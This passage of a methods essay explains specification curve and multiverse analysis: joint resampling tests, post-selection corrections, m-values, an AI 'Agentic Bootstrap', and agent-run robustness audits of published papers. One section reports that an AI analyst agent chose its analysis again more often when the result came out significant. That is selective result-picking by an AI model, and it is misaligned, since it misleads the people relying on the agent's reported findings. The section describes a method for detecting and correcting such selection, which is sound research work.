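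With thousands of specifications, the dots on the plot overlap. For the hurricane study, Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and 200 random others. In the supplement to the published paper, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), they suggest plotting how common an option is at each point along the curve. About half of the specifications with the lowest estimates had no control for the year of the storm, compared with about a fifth of those near the median. Leaving out the year also produced some of the highest estimates. A reader who compared only the average estimates with and without the control could have missed this pattern.

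### Four summary figures

Suppose the 12 specifications of the tutoring lottery give the results below. The numbers are invented, and the effect is weaker than in the earlier example.

| Skipped questions | Adjusted for last year's score, movers kept | Adjusted, movers dropped | Not adjusted, movers kept | Not adjusted, movers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
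| Ignored | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Pupil dropped | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Each number is a *signed z*. For specification k,

z_k = d × (estimate_k / standard error_k)

where d is 1 if the published effect is positive and −1 if it is negative. A positive z therefore always means that the estimate has the published sign. A z further from zero than 1.645 corresponds to p < .10, and one further than 1.96 corresponds to p < .05. Some methods, such as randomization inference, give a p-value without a standard error, but an analyst can convert that p-value into the matching z.

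With K specifications, the main summaries are:

- **Sign share** = (number with z_k > 0) / K. Here it is 10/12, or 83%.
- **Support share** at cutoff α = (number with z_k > 0 and p_k < α) / K. Here it is 6/12, or 50%, at p < .10 and 4/12, or 33%, at p < .05.
- **Median signed z** = the middle value of z_k. With 12 values it is halfway between the sixth and the seventh, (1.7 + 1.4)/2 = 1.55.
- **Influence of a choice** = the highest support share under any of its options minus the lowest.

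The support share falls from 50% to 33% without any change in the data, because two results lie between the cutoffs. Gao and Xiao used a different cutoff in each of their two studies, so the support shares from those studies aren't directly comparable.

Each row of the table shows the results for one rule for skipped questions. At p < .10, all four results are significant when skipped questions count as wrong, two are when the analyst ignores them, and none are when the analyst drops the pupil. The share of significant results therefore ranges from 100% to 0%, which gives the rule an influence of 100 percentage points. Adjusting for last year's score has an influence of 33 points (67% against 33%).

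Influence reflects only the changes that move a result across the significance cutoff. Dropping the pupils who changed school lowers z in all six comparisons, but the choice to keep or drop them has no influence at p < .10, because three of the six results are significant either way. At p < .05, its influence is 33 points. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) compares four ways of measuring how sensitive results are to a choice and recommends one based on the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of results under each option.

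In Paper A of Gao and Xiao's ten-paper study, 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome supported the claim (p < .05), compared with 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The choice of definition therefore had an influence of 56 points. Readers can use this figure to identify which decision to examine, which they couldn't do from the overall support share of 30%.

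### What the summaries leave out

The sign share doesn't reflect the size or precision of the estimates, so one barely above zero counts as much as one with a z of 2.9. The support share doesn't reflect the size of the effect either, and a result in the claimed direction counts as support at p = .049 but not at p = .051. Insignificant results and significant results in the wrong direction count equally as failures to support the claim.

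The median signed z avoids the cutoff, but it depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. With four times as many pupils and the same estimates, every z would double. Gao and Xiao need such a measure to compare papers whose outcomes have different units. A district deciding whether tutoring is worth the money would learn more from the median estimate in maths test points.

A median can also fall in a range that contains no results. Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Robustness of Mediation Analysis Results Using Multiverse Analysis* that earlier multiverses had produced distributions of estimates with several peaks, which neither a mean nor a median describes well. The tutoring grid that mixed total and direct effects produced such a distribution.

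Averaging the p-values is worse. Steegen's team mentioned this as a possible overall test, but *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* cautions against it. In the tutoring example, the average is about .26, although a third of the results are below .05. If half the specifications had a z of 3 and the other half a z of −3, the average p-value would be about .003, which would look like strong evidence of an effect even though its direction was unclear.

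All these figures also depend on how finely the analyst divides the options. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth rule for skipped questions that gives nearly the same results as counting them as wrong. The support share at p < .10 rises from 6/12 to 10/16, or 63%. If the new rule instead gives nearly the same results as dropping the pupil, the share falls to 6/16, or 38%. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their measure counts each specification once, even if it closely resembles others. In Paper A, the 216 specifications gave only 191 distinct estimates.

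For the same reason, a support share of 50% doesn't mean the claim has a 50% chance of being true. Short and colleagues warn against treating a result's frequency in a multiverse as the probability that it is correct.

### Why 12 results are not 12 tests

If tutoring had no effect, each specification would have a 2.5% chance of being significant in the predicted direction at p < .05. In the example, four of the 12 are. If the specifications were independent, four or more such results would occur by chance about once in 6,000 studies. The evidence is weaker than that because the specifications use mostly the same pupils and test scores. If a few strong pupils happen to win tutoring places in the lottery, they raise most of the 12 estimates at once.

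How much this matters depends on how strongly the results are correlated. If all 12 were identical, they would all be significant in the predicted direction 2.5% of the time. If they formed three independent blocks of four identical results, the chance of four or more being significant in that direction would be 1 − 0.975³, or about 7%. If all 12 were independent, that chance would be about one in 6,000.

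Researchers sometimes treat specifications as independent. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, a study of brain activity, ran 576 specifications for each effect and used a binomial test to check whether more than 5% of the results were significant. In a subset of 288 specifications, about 7.6% had to be significant to pass the test. That threshold would be right for 288 separate samples, but these specifications reused the same participants, so the share of significant results could exceed it by chance much more than 5% of the time.

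### The joint test

Simonsohn and colleagues avoid having to work out these correlations. They create many datasets in which the treatment has no effect, run every specification on each, and observe what chance produces. For the tutoring lottery, the test works like this:

1. Run all 12 specifications on the real data and calculate a summary, such as the number of significant results in the predicted direction.
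2. Shuffle the column that records who was offered tutoring, and leave everything else unchanged. Any remaining link between the offer and the scores is now an accident.
3. Run all 12 specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the same summary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Simonsohn and colleagues used 500 shuffles.
5. The joint p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with a summary at least as extreme as the real one.

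If 30 of the 500 shuffled datasets had four or more significant results in the predicted direction, the joint p-value would be 30/500 = .06. This test accounts for the correlations among the 12 specifications' results, because all 12 analyze the same pupils in each shuffled dataset, just as they do in the real one.

The published version of the method uses three summaries: the median estimate, the share of significant results in the predicted direction, and a combined z. The last of these is *Stouffer's method*, which adds up the z-values and divides by the square root of their number. In the example, that gives

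16.4 / √12 = 4.73

For 12 independent tests, a combined z this large would have a p-value of about two in a million. But if every pair of z-values had a correlation of 0.8 when there was no effect, the standard deviation of their sum would be √(12 + 132 × 0.8), or about 10.8, compared with √12, or about 3.5, for independent tests. The sum of 16.4 would then be only 1.5 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of about .13. For this reason, Simonsohn and colleagues compare the combined z with its values in the resampled data rather than with a standard table.

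Shuffling also limits false positives when the model is wrong. In a simulation, Simonsohn and colleagues generated counts that didn't follow the Poisson distribution and analyzed them with Poisson regression, using five imperfect measures of the same cause. When that cause had no effect, each regression gave a false positive over 40% of the time, while the joint tests did so 5% of the time or slightly more. This protection came from the resampling, since each regression's false-positive rate also fell to 5% when it was resampled by itself. Combining the five regressions helped detect real effects, and the combined z was the most sensitive of the three summaries.

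### Hurricanes and job applications

In their 2015 version, Simonsohn and colleagues tested the published claim about hurricane names and two from a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, or names such as Emily and Greg. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that employers called applicants with Black names less often, and that these applicants gained less from a better résumé. Simonsohn and colleagues combined two types of regression, three samples (men, women or both) and 15 measures of résumé quality into 90 specifications.

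This version used the sign share where the later one uses the combined z. Joint p-values are in brackets:

| Claim | Median estimate | Sign share | Support share (p < .05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine names make hurricanes deadlier | 1.63 more deaths (.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (.156) | 37 of 1,728 (.850) |
| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (< .002) | 90 of 90 (.125) | 85 of 90 (< .002) |
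| Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points less (.030) | 79 of 90 (.13) | 13 of 90 (.162) |

Most surprisingly, almost 99% of the hurricane specifications had the predicted sign, but the joint p-value for that share was .156. Shuffling the hurricane names often produced curves that lay almost entirely on one side of zero, because most specifications are affected by the same chance patterns in the data. Simonsohn and colleagues counted agreement on either sign as equally extreme.

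For callbacks, all 90 specifications agreed in sign, so a shuffled dataset could tie with the real data but not be more extreme. Simonsohn and colleagues count each tie as half, so the p-value of .125 means that about 25% of the shuffled datasets also had unanimous signs. The evidence of discrimination comes from the other two columns, where none of the 500 shuffled datasets matched the real data.

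Ignoring the correlations would change the conclusion about better résumés. A binomial test like the one in the brain-activity study would give a p-value of about .0005 for 13 or more significant results out of 90, whereas the joint test gives .162. The claim is also significant by only one of the three summaries, so an author who could choose the summary after seeing the results would have another way to report selectively.

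Shuffling requires that any unit could have received any treatment. A lottery guarantees this for tutoring, but the assumption is less certain for hurricanes. The official lists have mixed male and female names only since 1979, so a storm in 1960 could not have received some of the names in the dataset.

### When nobody assigned the treatment

Shuffling removes too much from the data when tutoring was not assigned by lottery. If families sign their children up, the tutored pupils may have had higher scores the year before. Shuffling the sign-ups would remove that difference along with any effect of tutoring, so the shuffled data would no longer resemble the real data.

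For such data, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that removes only the estimated effect. Pipal, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends*, describe the steps in a study of speeches in seven European parliaments:

1. Estimate every specification on the real data. Call the estimated effect in specification k b_k.
2. For each specification, subtract that effect from the outcome: y*_k = y_k − b_k × x_k, where x_k is the variable under study.
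3. Draw as many rows as the dataset has, at random and with replacement, and use the same rows for every specification.
4. Run every specification on the drawn rows.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a total of 500 draws, and count how often at least as many results are significant as in the real data.

If one specification estimates that tutoring adds 0.3 standard deviations, step 2 subtracts 0.3 from the score of every tutored pupil. Rerunning that specification would then give an effect of exactly zero, but the tutored pupils would still have had higher scores last year. Using the same rows for every specification in step 3 preserves the correlations between the specifications' estimates.

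Pipal and colleagues ran up to 1,296 models per country to test, among other things, whether politicians from culturally conservative parties speak more negatively. The joint test was significant in five of the seven countries. Conservatives were more negative in the Netherlands and Sweden, but more positive in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom. Someone who studied only one of these parliaments could have reported a robust result that was reversed in a neighbouring country.

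Spain had the largest median effect, −0.37 compared with at most 0.05 in either direction elsewhere, but its joint p-value was at least .99. It also had the smallest sample, and none of its estimates were significant. A test that counts significant results can't detect an effect if the real data have no significant results, because every resampled dataset has at least as many. A test based on the median might have given a different result.

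The number of draws also affects the precision of the joint p-value. With 500 draws, a p-value near .05 has a margin of about .02 in either direction from random sampling alone. With 10,000 draws, the margin is about .004. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to the specr package on R-universe, recommends at least 1,000 draws and preferably 10,000. For a grid of 192 specifications, 10,000 draws means almost two million regressions, which is fast for simple models and slow for complicated ones.

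The developers long hesitated to include the test and added it only because users kept asking for it. They worry that people will apply it to specifications that aren't interchangeable, where they consider any such test futile. The bootstrap also can't remove confounding. If every specification leaves out last year's score, the joint test may correctly find that tutored pupils score higher, even if tutoring does nothing.

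### Paper A and its placebo dates

Gao and Xiao's Paper A is even harder to test because the policy it studies began on a single date, so there were no treated and untreated units whose labels an agent could shuffle. The designated test instead compared the real date with 172 placebo dates.

In the real data, all 216 specifications gave a positive effect. The joint p-value was .035 for the median estimate and .006 for the share of positive and significant results. A p-value of .035 means that five or six of the 172 placebo dates gave a median at least as extreme as the real one.

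These p-values were .09 and .12 before the correction that followed the code review. Placebo windows that include the true date pick up part of any real effect, which makes the placebo estimates larger and the estimate for the true date less unusual.

GPT-6 Astra rejected the test because nobody had drawn the policy date at random from a set of possible dates, so there was no reason to treat other dates as equally likely starting points. This objection is serious because outcomes may drift with the seasons or the economy, and tests at neighbouring dates share much of their data, so 172 dates provide far fewer than 172 independent comparisons. Gao and Xiao present their choice as one defensible decision. All 216 estimates were positive regardless of the test, but judging whether that agreement could be due to chance depends on it.

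### Choosing one specification afterwards

A significant joint test supports only the conclusion that at least one specification has a non-zero effect, without identifying which one. An author who has seen the 12 tutoring results might want to report the specification with a z of 2.9 and a p-value of .004, but that p-value isn't adjusted for the other 11 specifications.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This gives .045 for the z of 2.9 and .11 for the z of 2.6, so only the first remains significant. The correction is valid no matter how the tests are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap as much as these do.

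*Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (Girardi, Vesely and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that accounts for the overlap. It first calculates each pupil's contribution to the estimated effect. In a linear regression, this is the part of the pupil's tutoring that the control variables don't predict, multiplied by the part of the pupil's score that a model without tutoring doesn't explain. If tutoring has no effect, the contributions average zero. The method therefore flips the signs of randomly chosen pupils' contributions, using the same flips in every specification, and recalculates all the test statistics. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the statistics become by chance.

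One way to use these repetitions is to record the largest statistic across all 12 specifications in each one. Suppose the top three specifications in the original data have statistics of 2.9, 2.6, and 2.3, and the recorded maximum exceeds these values in 2%, 4%, and 9% of the repetitions. These percentages are the three specifications' corrected p-values. The author may then report either of the top two as significant at the .05 level, even after seeing all the results, but not the third.

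This controls the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive in the set. The joint test of Simonsohn and colleagues controls it only when no specification has an effect, which statisticians call weak control. Girardi and colleagues' method has strong control, which holds even if some specifications have an effect and others don't. Girardi and colleagues also object that the specification-curve test is limited to simple cases related to linear models, whereas their method covers a broader class that includes models for counts and yes-or-no outcomes. A Poisson simulation by Simonsohn and colleagues suggests, but doesn't prove, that their test can work outside linear models.

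The original method assumes independent observations, which fails when pupils share a school or take several tests. Vesely and Andreella (2026) extend it to such data in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*. They fit a separate model within each school, reduce each school to one number, and flip signs for whole schools. This spares the analyst from having to describe exactly how pupils in the same school resemble each other, where errors can inflate false positives. But the school-level numbers can be unreliable when schools are small, and the theory relies on having many schools. Besides the corrected p-values, the method gives a lower bound on how many specifications have an effect, such as "at least three of the 12".

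Another approach uses *e-values*, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no effect, so that a value of 20 or more then occurs at most 5% of the time. An average of e-values is still an e-value however correlated they are, so researchers can average them across the correlated analyses in a multiverse. But Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*, found that e-values had only moderate power to detect effects unless samples or effects were large. They did slightly worse than p-values with a standard correction for correlated tests, except in large multiverses.

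All these corrections account only for chance, so a corrected p-value can still be small because a specification is biased. They also cover only the specifications in the set, so if the author tried 30 analyses and included 12, they correct for only 12.

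## Measuring how extreme one reported result is

A reader who has only one published number can't use the corrections for choosing one specification afterwards, but may still want to know whether other analysts would have got a similar result from the same data. For this, Miao and colleagues proposed the *m-value*, the probability that a defensible analysis, drawn from a stated distribution of analyses, gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

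### The m-value

A p-value holds the analysis fixed and imagines new data. An m-value holds the data fixed and imagines new analyses:

m = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

Here D is the observed data, t₀ is the reported result, A is an analysis drawn at random from the distribution Π, and T(D, A) is the result of that analysis, such as its z. Doubling the smaller tail probability puts the m-value on the same scale as a two-sided p-value.

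In practice, an analyst estimates m from the share of K specifications in each tail. The 12 tutoring specifications gave z-values of 2.9, 2.6, 2.3, 2.1, 1.9, 1.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6. If the published result is 2.9, one specification in 12 is at least as high, so m = 2/12, or 0.17. The smallest nonzero estimate is 2/K, so an estimate below 0.05 needs more than 40 specifications. A result more extreme than all K specifications gets an estimate of zero, which may only mean that K is too small.

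The m-value depends on where a result lies among the others, not on how strong the evidence is. The z-values −0.6 and 2.9 both have an m-value of 0.17, although their p-values are .55 and .004. If 100 specifications all had z-values between 4 and 6, the highest would have an m-value of 0.02, even though every specification supported the claim. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, likewise object that a small m-value doesn't measure the strength of the evidence against the result's own null hypothesis.

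Miao and colleagues therefore read the p-value and m-value together. They call a significant result with a large m-value a "robust signal", but that label is too strong. The tutoring specification with a z of 2.3 has a p-value of .02 and an m-value of 0.5, which makes it significant and typical of its set, yet only four of the 12 specifications are significant at the .05 level.

The m-value is more useful for a large collection of reports. If each report were a random draw from Π, all m-values would be equally likely, and about 5% of them would be below 0.05. If the share below 0.05 is much larger, the reports differ from random draws in some way.

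### The Agentic Bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap resamples data. Miao and colleagues' *Agentic Bootstrap* resamples analyses, using AI analysts:

1. A language model reads the research question and a description of the data, and writes personas with opposing beliefs and one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents run under each persona, and each fits many models.
3. The system logs every model, including those the agent would never have reported.
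4. Other agents repair faulty standard errors and then pass or fail each specification.
5. The specifications that pass form the reference distribution, with equal weight for each.
6. The analyst finds the reported result's place in that distribution and doubles the smaller tail.

For immigration and support for welfare, this left 4,392 specifications. The median effect was −0.17 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share, which is close to zero. With the other choices held constant, measuring immigration by the share of residents born abroad cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while measuring it by recent net migration multiplied them by about five.

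The middle 95% of the z-values ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could give a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the effect estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. For this question, the choice of analysis therefore creates more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents, although some of that uncertainty arises because the analyses did not all estimate the same quantity.

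### The human reports

Miao and colleagues then computed m-values for 897 specifications from 42 of the human teams that Breznau and colleagues had recruited, using the same $100 reference distribution for all of them.

Of the human reports, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws, and 1.8% had one below 0.01. Among the statistically significant human reports, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant specifications. Miao and colleagues say this excess is consistent with substantial selective reporting.

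That conclusion holds only if the agents' specifications resemble what the teams could reasonably have reported and the excess is too large to be explained by chance. The teams must also have had other results that they left out, and the extreme results must come from selection rather than from unusual but good analyses.

### Whether the agents' pool is a fair comparison

Changing the personas can change the m-value. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of adding an extremely anti-immigration persona, which could make a strongly negative report look ordinary even though the report and the data stayed the same. In the tutoring example, adding three specifications with z-values above 2.9 would raise the m-value of the 2.9 result from 0.17 to 8/15, or 0.53.

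Miao and colleagues accept this dependence. They define the m-value only relative to a declared distribution and ask users to fix and report the models, personas and prompts. They also rebuilt the distribution with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in place of Claude. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93, and for 93% of the human reports, both m-values were on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

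The 93% agreement on which reports to flag is better evidence than the rank correlation. Both sets start from the same human z-values, so any two distributions with similar centres will rank the reports in much the same order. Two unrelated sets that each flagged 13.5% of the reports would agree only about 77% of the time. But both models had the same instructions about which kinds of choice to vary, so comparing them doesn't show what different instructions would have produced.

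The personas may also stop working. Gunsilius and colleagues report that the newest models seem harder to steer this way. If so, the same procedure could produce a narrower distribution with a newer model, and more reported results would look extreme.

About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had tried, so the pool doesn't show what other analyses of that type would have found.

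The agents' specifications had also been through repair and review, whereas Miao and colleagues took the human results as reported. This matters because immigration varies by country, so treating the survey's roughly 152,000 respondents as independent within each country usually makes the z-value far too large. Breznau and colleagues note that some teams did not use multilevel models to adjust for this, although others clustered their standard errors. A team that made no adjustment could report a result in the tail because of a statistical mistake.

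The published percentages give some support to this explanation. Every z-value outside the range from −5.3 to 2.9 is significant, so these percentages imply that about 34% of the human reports were significant (13.5/40), compared with about 30% of the agents' specifications (5/16.7). The teams found significant results only slightly more often than the agents did, but their significant results were more extreme. A team looking only for significance could stop at a z of 2, but one looking for a dramatic result might go further, so these figures don't rule out selection.

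### Whether chance could explain the excess

Miao and colleagues report p-values below one in a billion for the difference between the human m-values and random draws. Their test treats the 897 reports as independent, but the average team contributed 21 of them, usually with the same data preparation and similar models. About 121 reports had m-values below 0.05, compared with about 45 expected from random draws. The excess of 76 is fewer reports than four average teams submitted, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for all of it.

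The agents' specifications are not independent, because many come from the same run. With K independent specifications, the standard error of an estimated m-value is about √(m(2 − m)/K), which is 0.005 for an m-value of 0.05 and 4,392 specifications. If all the specifications from each run were identical, there would be only 60 independent results, one per run, and the standard error would be 0.04. The actual standard error is between these two values.

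Miao and colleagues address this by resampling whole runs when they compute the uncertainty of an m-value. They don't seem to have done the same when comparing significant results from humans and agents. They report that significant human results were 2.4 times as likely as significant agent results to have an m-value below 0.05, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. The standard formula for independent observations gives the same interval, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

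The choice of teams may also matter. The comparison included only the 42 teams with a clear prior belief about whether the hypothesis was true. If the excluded teams reported results closer to the middle, the figure for the whole project would be below 13.5%.

### Whether the teams selected their results

Selective reporting needs unreported results, and the original project gave the teams little reason to have any. Besides guaranteeing co-authorship regardless of the findings, Breznau and colleagues asked every team to submit an analysis plan before running its models. Teams could change their preferred models after submitting, even once they had seen everyone else's results, and none chose to. (Some results did change after the organizers found coding mistakes.)

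Most teams also reported at least 12 models, because they tested each of the six welfare questions with both immigration measures. A team that reports all 12 is publishing a small multiverse, and it has not selected its most extreme result any more than its least extreme one. Engzell observed that much of the variation in the project was within teams. He also found a similarly broad range among the 174 estimates in the earlier paper that the teams first reproduced.

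None of this rules out selection. The teams had worked with part of the data before they wrote their plans, so they could have learned which choices favoured which answer. The project's records can't settle the question because they don't show which specifications researchers tried and discarded, according to *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), the source of the human results that Miao and colleagues used.

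Borjas and Breznau did find indirect evidence. Teams favouring looser immigration laws reported more positive effects than teams favouring tougher ones, after adjusting for discipline and experience (p = .008). Combinations of five design decisions, including the choice between the two immigration measures, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. But only nine of the 71 teams were classed as anti-immigration, and the raw differences were small.

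Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the result to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. After correcting the error, they found no significant effect of ideology. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, rejected the criticism and noted that their original paper had acknowledged its small sample. Even if the gap is real, it may arise because researchers with different beliefs consider different designs sensible before seeing any results.

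Records of a paper's earlier versions would be better evidence. One of the ten papers that Gao and Xiao examined had an earlier public version with a test that the published version left out, and the agents found no significant effect when they reproduced that test. Gao and Xiao still decline to infer selective reporting or intent from such cases, because analyses can change during peer review and authors may have good reasons that they never wrote down.

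### When the unusual analysis is the better one

The m-value treats common results as normal, but a result can be common because many analysts made the same mistake. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's example, only one of 32 specifications was fully justified. If that specification gave the highest estimate, its m-value would be 2/32, or 0.06, and the best analysis would look the most suspicious. In their larger grid of 243 specifications, its m-value would be 2/243, or 0.008.

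Miao and colleagues respond that Π contains only analyses without major methodological errors. This helps if the reviewer catches the errors, which is doubtful because its rejections only weakly matched those of human experts. The reviewer also only passes or fails each analysis, so an adequate one counts as much as an excellent one.

In the human project, participants rated the quality of other teams' models from descriptions, without seeing the results. On a standardized scale, the average rating was 0.35 for teams with moderate views on immigration, 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. The more opinionated teams may therefore have used worse methods. But Borjas and Breznau caution that raters may have preferred conventional designs, and that an unconventional design may come closer to the truth.

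A small m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the authors chose their analysis. If they can give a good reason that doesn't depend on the result, the m-value shouldn't count against them.

### Replaying the agent on other data

When an AI agent produced the result, there is a more direct way to check for selection. Gunsilius and colleagues keep the agent and its prompt fixed and vary the data. They draw random subsamples of the original dataset and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at least as small as the reported one, restart the agent on some from each group, and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. The corrected p-value is

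p_corrected = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

where a₁ is the share of restarts that choose the analysis when its p-value is that small, and a₀ is the share when it is larger. If the two are equal, the p-value stays the same. Suppose the agent reports p = .03, and chooses the analysis again in 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is .018/(.018 + .194), or about .085.

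Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on the immigration data with the model GPT-6-Luna. The agent explicitly tried to limit its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

This corrects the p-value without anyone having to decide which other analyses are defensible. It assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and chooses in much the same way on smaller samples. It corrects only for the agent's own selection, not for a person rewriting the prompt after seeing a disappointing result. It can't be used on the 42 human teams, because researchers can't repeat their analysis without remembering the first attempt.

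## What agent-run multiverses found in published papers

Gao and Xiao conducted one study of ten management papers and another of 324 finance papers. In both, specifications kept the sign of the published result much more often than they kept its statistical significance.

### Ten papers with the authors' own data

The ten papers came from a leading management journal's archive of more than 400 sets of data and code. Gao and Xiao chose three while building the pipeline, five at random from one year's non-experimental papers, and two because of their subject. They dropped no paper after seeing its results, but ten papers chosen this way can't show how common fragile findings are in the journal.

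The grids contained 1,755 specifications. The table gives the results under the designated inference, with a cutoff of p < .05 for the support share:

| Result | Sign share | Support share | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
| Paper B | 72% | 9% | Level at which standard errors are clustered |
| Paper C | 95% | 3% | Level at which standard errors are clustered |
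| Paper D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | Very few treated units |
| Paper D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | Outcome observed only for a selected group |
| Paper E | 22% | 0% | Already-treated units used as controls |
| Paper F, main analysis | 100% | 67% | Functional form |
| Paper F, secondary analysis | 68% | 20% | Functional form |
| Paper G | 95% | 17% | Rule for cleaning the sample |
| Paper H | 77% | 0% | Choice of significance test |
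| Paper I | 64% | 10% | Groups drifting apart before treatment |
| Paper J | 93% | 47% | "Effect" visible before treatment |

The support share averaged 26% across the ten main results. The estimates also tended to be smaller than the published ones. In seven of the nine papers where Gao and Xiao could compare sizes, the median estimate was at most 60% of the published figure. Some shrinkage is expected if journals prefer significant results, because a noisy estimate has to be large to be significant.

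Paper B shows how a support share can understate the evidence. Its 9% covers only the paper's main method, which compares units that won a competitively awarded status with units that didn't. The paper also compares units just above and just below the selection margin, and nearly all the confidence intervals it reports for that comparison exclude zero. Gao and Xiao concluded that this second method provides the stronger evidence, although the agents did not run a separate grid for it.

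### Papers A, C and E

Paper A compares outcomes shortly before and after a policy change, and all 216 specifications gave a positive effect. The sample includes only cases in which a certain event occurred, so the most obvious threat to the design was that the policy might have changed how often the event occurred. The agents found no jump in either the frequency of the event or the size of the sample on the date of the policy change.

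The size of the effect held up less well. Without the control variables that the validator rejected, the median estimate was half the published one, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 42% to 85% of it. Most readers would probably still call the finding robust, even with a support share of only 30%. Whether chance could explain why all the estimates had the same sign depends on the disputed joint test.

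In Paper C, treatment varied between geographic areas, but the authors clustered their standard errors at a finer level. To see how much this can matter, suppose a policy covers whole counties and the data include 100 firms in each. If the outcomes of firms in the same county have a correlation of 0.05, treating the firms as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of

√(1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 2.4

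An estimate that seems to be 3.5 standard errors from zero (p < .001) is then only about 1.4 away (p = .15). This example is invented, but Paper C's own specification had the same change in p-value.

Only six of Paper C's 176 specifications supported the claim. Yet the median estimate was about 1.2 times the published one, and the eight specifications with the opposite sign all used unmatched comparison groups. These results give little reason to think the published effect is too large or has the wrong sign, but they show that the data contain much less information about the effect than the published p-value suggested.

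Paper E has a more basic problem. The agents broke its published estimate into its component comparisons and found that it came entirely from those that used already-treated units as controls. Of the 108 informative specifications (those whose samples include every treated unit before its treatment), 84, or 78%, had the opposite sign to the published estimate, and none of the 108 was significant in the published direction.

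Such comparisons can hide an effect or reverse its sign. In the earlier example of two states that adopted a law ten years apart, suppose instead that the law lowers the outcome. Around the second adoption, the outcome falls by three points in the early state and one point in the late state. An analyst who uses the early state as the control will conclude that the law raised the outcome by two points.

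The designated test gave Paper E's published specification a p-value of .15. Three ways of redrawing the treatment assignment gave p-values from .0015 to .33, so whether that specification is significant is debatable. This doesn't affect the grid's result, because no specification in the grid was significant in the published direction under any of these tests. The opposite conclusion also has little support, since only one of the 84 estimates with the opposite sign was significant.

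### What the papers said about their robustness

Five of the ten papers made an explicit robustness claim that their own data did not support. One said clustering at the level of treatment assignment did not change its results, but all its main specifications lost significance when the agents clustered this way. Paper E said its results were similar without some of the treated clusters, but without them the estimate fell to essentially zero. Paper A's robustness claim about its outcome definition did not hold under the alternative definition. The other two papers made misleading statements about diagnostic checks. Readers rely on such statements because they usually can't see the results behind them.

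When authors explained an important choice, the agents' checks often supported it. For example, Paper F argued for a particular functional form, and its main result held in every specification that used that form.

In the finance study, an agent picked the four to six choices that most threatened each paper's claim and checked what the authors had written about them. Gao and Xiao report that the papers did not discuss 42% of these 1,855 choices and gave a reason or a check for only 7%. For another 18%, the authors had made a testable statement that failed when the agent tested it.

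These percentages are less certain than the findings from the ten papers. The agents mostly worked with rebuilt data, so some statements may have failed because that data differed from the original. The agent also picked the threatening choices after seeing the grid results, so they don't represent the papers' choices in general. In a sample of 116 of these choices, the first coding found the papers silent on 42%, and a second model found them silent on 34%.

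### The finance papers

Gao and Xiao examined one main claim from each finance paper and ran 62,409 specifications in total. Of the 324 claims, 306 were about an effect in a particular direction, and Gao and Xiao compared 304 of these.

The mean support share was 25% and the median was 15% (p < .10). In 23% of cases, no specification supported the claim. All specifications supported the claim in 12 papers, and at least half did in 59. The mean sign share was 68%. Of the pooled specifications for all 306 claims, 32% had the opposite sign, 43% had the published sign but were not significant, and 25% supported the claim.

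If none of the effects existed and the tests were valid, about 5% of specifications would support a claim by chance. The 16 papers that reported no effect had a mean support share of 7%, close to that figure. Across the literature as a whole, support is higher than chance alone would produce, but much lower than the published results suggest.

Human researchers had already questioned research on the short-selling pilot, one of the 13 natural experiments. In *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, Black, Desai and colleagues (2022) reexamined four studies of the pilot's indirect effects using a common research design and found minimal support for those effects. In Gao and Xiao's study, the 39 directional claims about the pilot had a mean support share of 21%. The two results may not be fully independent, because the critique may have been in the models' training data.

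### Which claims were more robust

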